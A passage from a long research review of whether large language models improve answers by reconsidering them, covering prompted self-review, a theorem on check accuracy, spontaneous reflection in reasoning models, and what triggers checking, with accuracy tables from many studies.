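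Apparent gains also came from poor first prompts. On a writing task with set requirements, an earlier method had raised scores from 44 to 67 per cent, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8 per cent, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1. They also object that a review takes two extra calls to the model, which could instead produce two more answers for a vote. On GSM8K, voting over three answers raised the score of another version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7 to 82.5 per cent.

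### How the wording changes the result

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues replied that the experiments of Huang and colleagues had pushed models into changing their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly answers "field". When told to find problems with this answer, it says that snakes also live in forests, and when told to improve the answer, it switches to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

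Liu and colleagues compared three wordings of the request to reconsider on six sets of questions. They told the model to find problems, asked it whether the answer was correct or incorrect, or used a neutral wording that avoided all such words. The table gives the average for each wording.

| Model | First answer (%) | "Find problems" (%) | "Correct or incorrect" (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
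| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

With the neutral wording, three of the four models gain accuracy instead of losing it, but by about one point or less. GPT-3.5's rise on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92 to 76.00 per cent, amounts to one question out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues give no error bars.

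Their other condition is zero temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the right verdict, it will reach the wrong one 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero. GPT-3.5 did lose more from reviewing as the temperature rose, while GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed. But temperature cannot explain most of the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero, and the losses under "find problems" in the table also occurred at zero.

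Zhang tested the wording again on BoolQ with 11 open-weight models. Each model reviewed the same first answers under five instructions. The neutral one told it to check for consistency and to change nothing unless the passage clearly contradicted the answer. Two others pressed it, mildly or strongly, to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with the neutral instruction, and the stronger the push to switch, the more the spoiled answers outran the corrected ones. This supports Liu and colleagues on the ranking of prompts but not on their claim that a fair prompt brings out a universal ability. (Zhang has no uncertainty intervals for these averages either.)

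In the wider comparison, accuracy on BoolQ fell for 20 of 28 models. It changed by less than a point for 18 of the 28, and the largest gain was 1.7 points. A few losses were severe. Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters, fell from 91.4 to 30.5 per cent. That is well below chance on yes/no questions, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer, which Zhang counts as wrong.

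### How the task changes the result

The most favourable evidence comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, of which DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large have open weights. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables, typically 19, to true or false so that every clause in a list, typically of 40, holds. As in CountDown, a solution is easier to check than to find, since checking only requires going through the clauses. The paper also used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic problems. The values of h and b below are derived from its reported outcomes.

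| Task | Model | First answer (%) | After review (%) | Wrong put right (h, %) | Right spoiled (b, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50 | 6 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 58 | 1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 0 |
| HLE | Mistral Large | 9.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 63 |
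| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 19 | 52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

Accuracy rises in every row, but for different reasons on SAT and HLE. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose only because they had so few right answers at the start. At DeepSeek V3.1's rates on HLE, a review would leave accuracy unchanged if it started at about 22 per cent, and lower it if it started higher.

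The SAT result is open to Huang and colleagues' objection about weak first prompts. The first prompt asks for an assignment that satisfies all the clauses, while the review prompt tells the model to check each clause one by one. Some of the gain might appear without review if the first prompt included the same instruction.

This problem is worse for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks on which Stav and colleagues also report gains. For questions without options, the first prompt describes the model as a "short-answer engine" and asks for the exact string or number, whereas the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. The second answer may be better only because it is the first one the model reasons about. Liu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. The model scored 75.35 per cent when it answered without a chain of thought,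 and 75.92 per cent when it then reviewed that answer, reasoning before it judged. It also scored 75.92 per cent when it reasoned in its first answer and did no review.

Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each of the 23 tasks on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain rose with both ratings (rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning). Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. The correlation with reasoning could also arise if the first answers lacked reasoning. The correlation with ease of verification is harder to explain that way, and it fits the results on SAT.

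Zhang's largest gains also need to be interpreted with caution. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B answered 21.7 per cent of questions correctly before any review, but Liu and colleagues measured 83.6 per cent for the same model. First answers in Zhang's experiment were evidently far worse than such models can produce, which left a lot of room for improvement on a second attempt. On Corr2Cause, a set of yes/no questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent. Three other models scored exactly 84.77 per cent before review, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise may therefore partly reflect a shift towards the answer that is more often correct.

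Word games often have no single right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7 per cent of turns in the association game Codenames, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and improved slightly.

### How accurate a check must be

A check can help even when it is often wrong. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified model that solves a problem in n steps. It checks each step as soon as it has written it, and if it rejects the step, it tries again from the same point. Three probabilities describe it:

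- μ is the chance that a proposed step is right.
- e₋ is the chance that the model rejects a right step.
- e₊ is the chance that it accepts a wrong step.

The theorem states that, with unlimited attempts, checking does not lower accuracy if and only if

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

and that accuracy stays the same only when the sum is exactly 1. To see why, consider the steps that the model accepts. It proposes and accepts a right step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. The share of right steps among those it accepts is therefore

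p = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

The value of p is larger than μ whenever the model accepts right steps more often than wrong ones (1 − e₋ > e₊). In the simplified problem a wrong step can never lead to a right answer, so accuracy over n steps is μⁿ without checking and pⁿ with it. Suppose μ is 0.9, there are ten steps, and the model rejects 30 per cent of right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones. Then p is 0.926, and checking raises accuracy from 35 to 47 per cent, but the model has to attempt about 15 steps instead of 10.

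A model that accepts steps at random has e₋ + e₊ = 1, so any check better than chance will do. Even GPT-4o's verdicts in the test by Zhao and colleagues would pass, with 0.235 + 0.690 = 0.925. Why, then, does a second look so often do harm? The theorem assumes that a model which wrongly rejects a right step can propose it again, with the same chance μ as before. On a yes/no question, a model that rejects its answer has to give the opposite one. In that case b equals e₋ and h equals 1 − e₊, and accuracy rises only if

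(1 − a)(1 − e₊) > a × e₋

If 90 per cent of the model's first answers are right and it accepts half of the wrong ones, it may reject no more than 5.6 per cent of its right answers, whereas the theorem would allow 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on e₋ becomes stricter if a rejected attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed.

The theory was tested on transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku without any natural language. To multiply 12 by 34, such a model might rewrite 12 × 34 + 0 as 12 × 30 + 48 and then as 12 × 0 + 408, labeling each step right or wrong. A program supplied the correct labels during training. On hard problems, checking and retrying improved accuracy for the two larger sizes but not for the smallest, which got worse at multiplication because it rejected too many correct steps. Going back to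 earlier steps helped only in Sudoku, where a wrong board often breaks a visible rule, whereas finding an error in a product requires redoing the calculation.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on problems as hard as those in training, but not on harder ones. In multiplication, the models came to reject fewer right steps but accept more wrong ones, so they became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts in training, since rejecting a right step uses one up. Whether large language models learn the same leniency is unknown, because the only examples the models in this study were trained on were labelled checks.

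### When a second look pays

The case for asking a model to reconsider is strongest when the question states conditions that the model can test one by one and the first answer often fails them, as in Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. The instruction should name those conditions without suggesting that the answer contains a mistake. If the model gave its first answer without reasoning, it is better to ask for reasoning at the start. The first answer is usually safer for yes/no questions that the model mostly gets right and for matters of taste, such as film recommendations.

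Newer models still fix some answers and get others wrong when they reconsider. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decide whether a research recommendation still holds despite errors in a simulator, and then review their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, corrected 31 wrong decisions but changed 10 right ones to wrong. The related GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a net gain of only two.

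A developer can also ask for a review only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide when to review, using features such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8 per cent when every first answer was kept, 72.3 when every answer was reviewed, and 86.0 when answers were reviewed selectively. But with Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier blocked the whole 27.6-point gain from reviewing. Zhang regards these results as exploratory, because the records do not show for every run that the test questions were separate from the training questions. Training such a classifier requires questions with known answers. The developer could use the same questions to measure h and b directly and check whether the model's accuracy is below h/(h + b).

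## How often do reasoning models check themselves unprompted, and what changes?

Reasoning models often review an answer, unprompted, before they reply to the user. *First Try Matters* studies these reviews in eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models worked on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (the competition that qualifies students for AIME), Olympiad Bench and the relatively easy Math500. Each model wrote 3,427 traces (a trace is the chain of thought from one attempt at a problem). More than half of them (1,920) come from only 60 AIME problems, because each model attempted every one of those 32 times.

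### Finding the answers in a trace

A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and recorded every line that gave an answer to the question. It was told not to solve the problem or judge the answers, except to finish a trivial last step, such as adding m and n when the answer is m + n and the line gives both. A program then marked each recorded answer right or wrong. Everything between one recorded answer and the next counts as one reflection. If the recorded answers are 12, 15 and 15, and 15 is right, the trace has one corrective reflection followed by one confirmatory one.

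Four people reviewed 426 answers that gpt-oss-120b had recorded from 100 traces and accepted 94 per cent. They saw only recorded answers, so this figure does not measure how many the model missed. Using a different extraction model or different instructions hardly changed where the first answer appeared in the trace.

The instructions also required gpt-oss-120b to record an answer every time the trace repeated it. If the reasoning model writes "so the answer is 15" and then puts 15 in a box on the next line, the repetition counts as a confirmatory reflection, although the model has checked nothing. Such repetitions inflate the count by an unknown amount.

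### What the second look changed

Over 90 per cent of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent were corrective. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. The table gives averages over the five collections. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong, calculated from the previous two columns.

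| Model | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Wrong first answers repaired, net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 8,692 | 2,240 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 5,061 | 894 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |
| R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 6,149 | 1,259 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,918 | 3,305 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| R1-0528 distilled, Qwen3 8B | 7,900 | 2,633 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 |
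| gpt-oss-20b | 3,763 | 1,005 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| Magistral Small | 9,465 | 6,477 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7,189 | 3,114 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |

According to *First Try Matters*, reflections after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. (The averages in the table give a slightly lower range for tokens, from 15 to 41 per cent.)

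The repair rates are net because the change in accuracy reflects only the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong. The models must have corrected at least this share of their wrong first answers, and more if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

### Why rare corrections can still matter

A check can only correct a wrong answer, and most first answers were right, so these low counts don't show that the checks are nearly useless. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right at first, and later corrects 2 of the 20 wrong answers. It has corrected a tenth of its errors, but only 2 per cent of all its answers. If it checks every answer four times, only 2 of its 400 checks, or 0.5 per cent, are corrective.

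Now suppose the same model repairs all 20 wrong answers. Only 20 of its 400 checks (5 per cent) are corrective, and most of the others confirm a right answer. We would therefore expect a high share of confirmatory checks from both an excellent checker and a useless one, as long as the first answers are mostly right.

The results for Qwen3-8B on Math500 show how far apart the percentages can be. Its traces contain 6.94 recorded answers on average, so its 500 traces contain about 2,970 reflections. Its accuracy rose from 92.2 to 97.4 per cent, a net gain of 26 answers. Those 26 repairs amount to

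- 0.9 per cent of reflections
- 5.2 per cent of traces
- 67 per cent of the 39 wrong first answers.

The last figure is probably too high. Human reviewers found about 6 per cent of the recorded answers faulty, and only 7.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Math500 were wrong. Some of the apparent errors may be intermediate numbers that gpt-oss-120b misidentified as answers, which Qwen3-8B would then seem to correct by finishing the calculation.

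Checking after the first answer had a lower net repair rate on harder problems, where there were more errors to find. Across the eight models, the rate ranged from 29 to 67 per cent on Math500, from 12 to 28 per cent on Olympiad Bench, and from −3 to 9 per cent on AIME 2024. (A negative rate means that the model changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.) Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 81.7 to 82.1 per cent, a net repair rate of 2 per cent.

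*First Try Matters* also counts a reflection as confirmatory when the model reviews a wrong answer and keeps it. The paper's figure of over 90 per cent therefore measures how often answers stay the same, and gives little indication of how well the models judge them.

### Why training on reflective traces helps

Models trained on traces full of reflections after the first answer do better, which is odd if those reflections add so little accuracy. *First Try Matters* tested this by shortening the training traces. It took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six versions, one cut after each of the first six recorded answers. It then ended the chain of thought at the cut and had R1 write its final reply. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the replies gave a different answer from the one at the cut. The paper also did this with traces by Qwen3-8B.

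Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens. Shorter traces left room for more problems, so the set with traces cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems, while the set with traces cut at the sixth covered 3,405. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

| Source of the traces | Gain from cutting at the sixth answer instead of the first | Part due to better first answers | Part due to later reflections |
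|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 points | 2.65 | 1.15 |

The models learned more from the longer traces, even though these covered half as many problems. Most of the gain came from more accurate first answers. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answers of two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

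The traces in this experiment mostly repeat a right answer, so they contain few examples of a model correcting itself. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of such examples. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had two traces by Qwen3-8B, one that included a correction and one that only confirmed a right answer. They trained models on one trace per problem and varied the share of traces with a correction from none to all. This made no consistent difference. After a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B's next answer was right 5.0 per cent of the time when no training trace had a correction and 5.3 per cent when every trace had one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1 and 3.6 per cent.

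The researchers suggest that reflective traces teach the model to solve problems better by showing several ways to reach the same answer. The models may instead have learned to check their work before giving a first answer, and catching errors at that stage would also improve first answers. The number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a model could use the same number of tokens differently.

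This uncertainty arises because the study misses every check made before a model's first recorded answer. If a model notices and fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, the study records only a correct first answer. These earlier checks may well outnumber the later ones. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the successive solutions that models write within one trace, and found that Qwen3-8B reflected 62.5 per cent less often in its last solution than in its first.

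### Checks on the way to an answer

*Self-Verification Dilemma* includes these earlier checks. It covers four open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1) on AIME, AMC and MATH500 problems. Software split each trace into steps at line breaks, and GPT-5 labelled the steps in two stages. In the first stage, it counted a step as a reflection only if the step referred explicitly to the model's own reasoning, as "I should check" does. Ordinary calculation did not count, even when it repeated earlier work. Reflections often made up around a third of all steps or more.

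At the second stage, GPT-5 used the surrounding steps to separate rechecks from changes of strategy and to label each recheck confirmatory or corrective. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 per cent of reflections were rechecks, depending on the problem set, and 85 to 95 per cent of those were confirmatory.

A human expert independently labelled 1,000 reflections and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7 per cent of them. The expert found 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so about one recheck in nine corrected something. The share in *First Try Matters* is much lower, at 2 per cent or less. The two figures are compatible because *First Try Matters* counts only changes to a whole answer between two statements of it, while this study also counts repairs to intermediate results.

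The share also depends on how much text counts as one check. A check can span several lines, and the line that begins it may get a different label from the line that finds the error. For another part of their work, the researchers collected about 10,000 longer passages, each with a recheck and the text around it. In roughly 30 per cent of these, the recheck had found an error or corrected a result. The longer passages probably explain some of the difference, but the problems also came from a different collection.

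How often checks find errors also depends on how many of the checked results are wrong. If 90 per cent of intermediate results are right, a model that rechecks them at random will find an error only 10 per cent of the time, even if every check is accurate. Judging the checks therefore requires knowing how many of the rechecked results were wrong. The labels do not show this, because GPT-5's instructions assign the same label to a check that misses an error and a check that confirms a right result.

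Interrupting every recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three of the models. Interrupting only rechecks that resembled past unnecessary ones changed average accuracy by less than a point and shortened the traces by 8 to 9 per cent.

### A last check on a finished answer

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often do a separate round of checking after producing an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined these rounds on mathematics problems and found almost no real corrections. R1 changed five wrong answers to right ones, but only by fixing their format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

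In most cases the check largely repeated the earlier reasoning. The models rarely analyzed why an attempt had failed, but R1 did in one trace. The problem stated that part of a triangle had an area of 288, while the coordinates in its diagram code gave the whole triangle an area of 81. R1 detected the contradiction, inferred that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure, and started again without them.

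These results look worse than the net repair rate of 14 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-0528 in the table above. However, DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a later version of R1, and the two studies start measuring a check at different points. *First Try Matters* starts from the first line that contains any answer, even a tentative one, whereas Chen, Wu and colleagues start once the model has produced an answer and turns to verifying it. A model may be more likely to change an answer it has only just proposed.

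Chen, Wu and colleagues also took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases. Because every case began with a wrong answer, the experiment could not measure how often the same prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Newer models and other subjects

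Evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because researchers count different events. Jiang and colleagues compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, using five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report the outcomes as shares of all cases except those in which both solutions were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, a right solution gave way to a wrong one in 13.0 per cent of these cases, a wrong one was followed by another wrong one in 79.9 per cent, and a wrong one by a right one in 7.1 per cent. The repair rate among wrong first solutions is therefore

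7.1 / (79.9 + 7.1) = 8.2 per cent

The same calculation gives 5 to 8 per cent for the five models on AIME 2025 and 1 to 4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Jiang and colleagues describe the share of spoiled solutions, which reaches 21.2 per cent, as the probability that later solutions mislead the model away from a right one. This overstates the risk because the calculation excludes right solutions that stayed right. Still, spoiled solutions outnumbered repaired ones for every model, whereas *First Try Matters* found small net gains on AIME 2025. A likely reason for the difference is that Jiang and colleagues compare complete solutions, many of which try a new approach. A model can also write a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer at the end.

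*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead counts the traces in which a model changes direction partway through. Such changes occurred in only 6.3 per cent of traces across all its models and subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, reached the right answer in 2.6 per cent of the traces with a change and 16.4 per cent of those without. This comparison does not establish the paper's claim that the changes are generally harmful, because a model may change direction mainly when it is already failing and would have low accuracy anyway.

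Some newer models may make better use of their checks. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that in traces by MiniMax-M2, a more recent reasoning model, passages of self-monitoring were more common when the answer was right, which was not true of the earlier models. But in a separate set of traces on competitive programming problems from CodeForces, reflection was no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones.

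The broadest evidence on recent models comes from picture puzzles. Guo, Qin and colleagues (*AhaPro*, 2026) gave eleven open and closed models 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in the shapes, positions and sounds of what they show. They compared the first answer in each visible chain of thought with the final one. They did not ask the models to reconsider, so the last two columns give h and b, the rates from the previous section, for spontaneous revision.

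| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Wrong put right (h, %) | Right spoiled (b, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.8 | 19.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
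| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 37.0 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6 | 86.4 | 15.8 | 1.8 |

All eleven models were more accurate in their last answers than in their first, but only Qwen 3.8 Max corrected more than a fifth of its wrong first answers. The table covers only traces with both answers available, which can make accuracy look much higher. Doubao 2.1 Pro got 86.4 per cent right on these traces but 41.2 per cent on all 400 puzzles, where a missing answer counts as wrong. The visible reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol averages only 105 characters per puzzle, so the first answer it shows may not be the first it reached.

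Guo and colleagues also examined traces in which a model openly noted a conflict between its answer and the clues. Depending on the model, 33 to 67 per cent of these traces contained no effective revision afterwards. In some, the model kept to its original reasoning, and in others it found a better reading of the puzzle and then dropped it. Models also repeat mistakes when researchers ask them to reflect. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models wrote trick questions under set rules, and after reflecting on their failures they broke the same rule again in 81 per cent of cases.

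## What makes a model start checking?

Most spontaneous checks do not change the result, so mistakes cannot be the only trigger. Other possible triggers are a faulty question, a difficult problem, a particular state inside the model, and habit from training. The evidence for most of these is at least partly experimental, because researchers changed the text, the model or its training and looked at whether the model checked more or less. The evidence for difficulty is only correlational, and easy and hard problems also differ in many other ways.

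### Errors in the reasoning so far

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, react to changes in their chains of thought. They used 600 mathematics problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, changed the last step before the cut, and had the same model continue eight times. The new text was misleading (a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain of thought on another topic), noise (random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia) or harmless (a correct step by another model). In a seventh condition, another model reworded the whole chain up to the cut without changing its content.

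A language model then labelled whether each of the next 20 sentences doubted the reasoning before it. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. Doubt rose immediately after every kind of change except the rewording, then returned to the baseline within about five sentences. Noise and misleading text raised it more than a correct step did.

So a change in the text can cause doubt even when it isn't an error. The Wikipedia paragraph in one example is about slavery in the United States and has no algebra errors. A distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters wrote "Wait" even after a correct step, then concluded that the step was right. These models may be reacting to text they would have been unlikely to write themselves. That could also explain part of their reaction to wrong steps, since another model wrote those.

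A test in *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of an error. The researchers used OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from every stage of its training. They had it continue two copies of the same partial solution, one with a single arithmetic error, and counted how often "wait" appeared within two sentences.

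| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error (%) | "Wait" after correct steps (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 |

The last column measures how well the word separates errors from correct steps:

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the second row, z(0.737) is 0.63 and z(0.254) is −0.66, so d′ is 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29. A word that appeared equally often in both cases would have a d′ of 0.

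An error therefore makes "wait" much more likely, but most uses of the word may still follow correct steps. If one step in ten is wrong, then at the rates in the second row, "wait" follows an error in 0.1 × 0.737 = 0.074 of all cases and a correct step in 0.9 × 0.254 = 0.229. About three quarters of the uses would then be false alarms.

Models also seem more likely to express doubt when the preceding text does. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the reworded chains expressed doubt less often (in 6.8 per cent of sentences), and so did the models' continuations (7.6 per cent). Accuracy fell more consistently after the rewording than after any other change. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces, by 22 to 62 per cent, but the other two wrote more than three times as much as before. The rewording may have changed other things too, so the experiment does not prove that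 fewer expressions of doubt lowered accuracy.

### Models without training in long reasoning

Reasoning models have been trained on many examples of self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on seven open-weight models, of which only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama-3.1-405B then inserted a mistake, such as a shifted decimal point or a wrong operator, and the original model finished the solution without being told about the change.

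| Model | GSM8K, unaltered (%) | GSM8K, with mistake (%) | MATH-500, unaltered (%) | MATH-500, with mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
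| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The two large ordinary models still solved more than 40 per cent of the school problems, so training in long reasoning is not essential for recovery. The three smaller ones mostly carried the mistake through to the end, much as the non-reasoning models did in Tsui's tests of planted errors. (Model size and training differ together here, so the table cannot separate their effects.)

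These percentages count correct final answers, which a model can reach without openly checking anything. Some corrections were silent, while others were explicit, as when Llama 3.3 calculated overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate and then wrote that the problem gives the factor as 1.2. This mistake contradicts a number in the question, which makes it easier to notice than a flaw in the method. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes they introduced may differ from those the models make on their own, and so may be artificially easy to correct.

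Style also affected QwQ. Its accuracy on GSM8K after a mistake was 24.0 per cent when another model had written the opening 100 tokens, compared with 66.4 per cent when QwQ had written them itself. Silver and colleagues concluded from the continuations that QwQ starts its usual self-questioning only if the text so far resembles its own. R1's accuracy hardly depended on which model had written the opening (87.0 against 89.3 per cent).

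Adding the word "Wait" can sometimes make a model start checking when it otherwise wouldn't. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each of their changes. This raised recovery by 7 to 21 percentage points when the inserted text was reasoning about another topic, but by about one point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact. The models evidently recovered from most of those errors without the added word.

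### Questions that have no answer

The fault can also lie in the question. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a premise from questions that had exactly one valid answer, so that they no longer did. They deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and compared the models' responses to the altered and original versions. They also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?".

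To find out when a model noticed something was wrong, the researchers split its reasoning into steps at blank lines. GPT-4o judged three times whether each step questioned whether the problem could be solved, and they used the majority verdict. The table gives the results for three open-weight reasoning models on the GSM8K problems.

| Model | "Wait" per response, complete question | "Wait" per response, number missing | Responses with suspicion (%) | Average step of first suspicion | Declined to answer (%) |
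|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 95.5 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 0.4 | 19.7 | 83.3 | 3.9 | 24.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 6.0 | 21.9 | 100 | 1.6 | 16.0 |

Removing a single number caused the rise in "wait", since the rest of the question stayed the same. Part of the rise comes from longer responses, which for R1 grew from 1,226 to 3,246 tokens. Per 1,000 tokens, R1's use of "wait" rose from 2.9 to 4.4 and "alternatively" from 1.4 to 5.2, while "check" fell from 2.0 to 1.2. These counts are crude, but they indicate that the missing number led R1 to guess what the question might mean more than to recheck a result.

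The models' suspicions mostly arose within the first few steps, but rarely determined their responses. QwQ-32B suspected all 50 undefined formulas but never declined to answer. The models continued by rereading the question, proposing an assumption, doubting it and proposing another.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy and format without limiting length. A reward for matching a known answer also gives a model no reason to decline, because every problem in such training has an answer. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model can acquire the habit by training on another model's responses. After training on 50 of R1's responses to undefined formulas, Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems and declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. Training in long reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's closed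 model o1 declined 55.7 per cent of the unanswerable GSM8K problems, more than the ordinary models GPT-4o (46.9) and Qwen2.5-32B (44.0), though it used about four times as many tokens.

### Easy and hard problems

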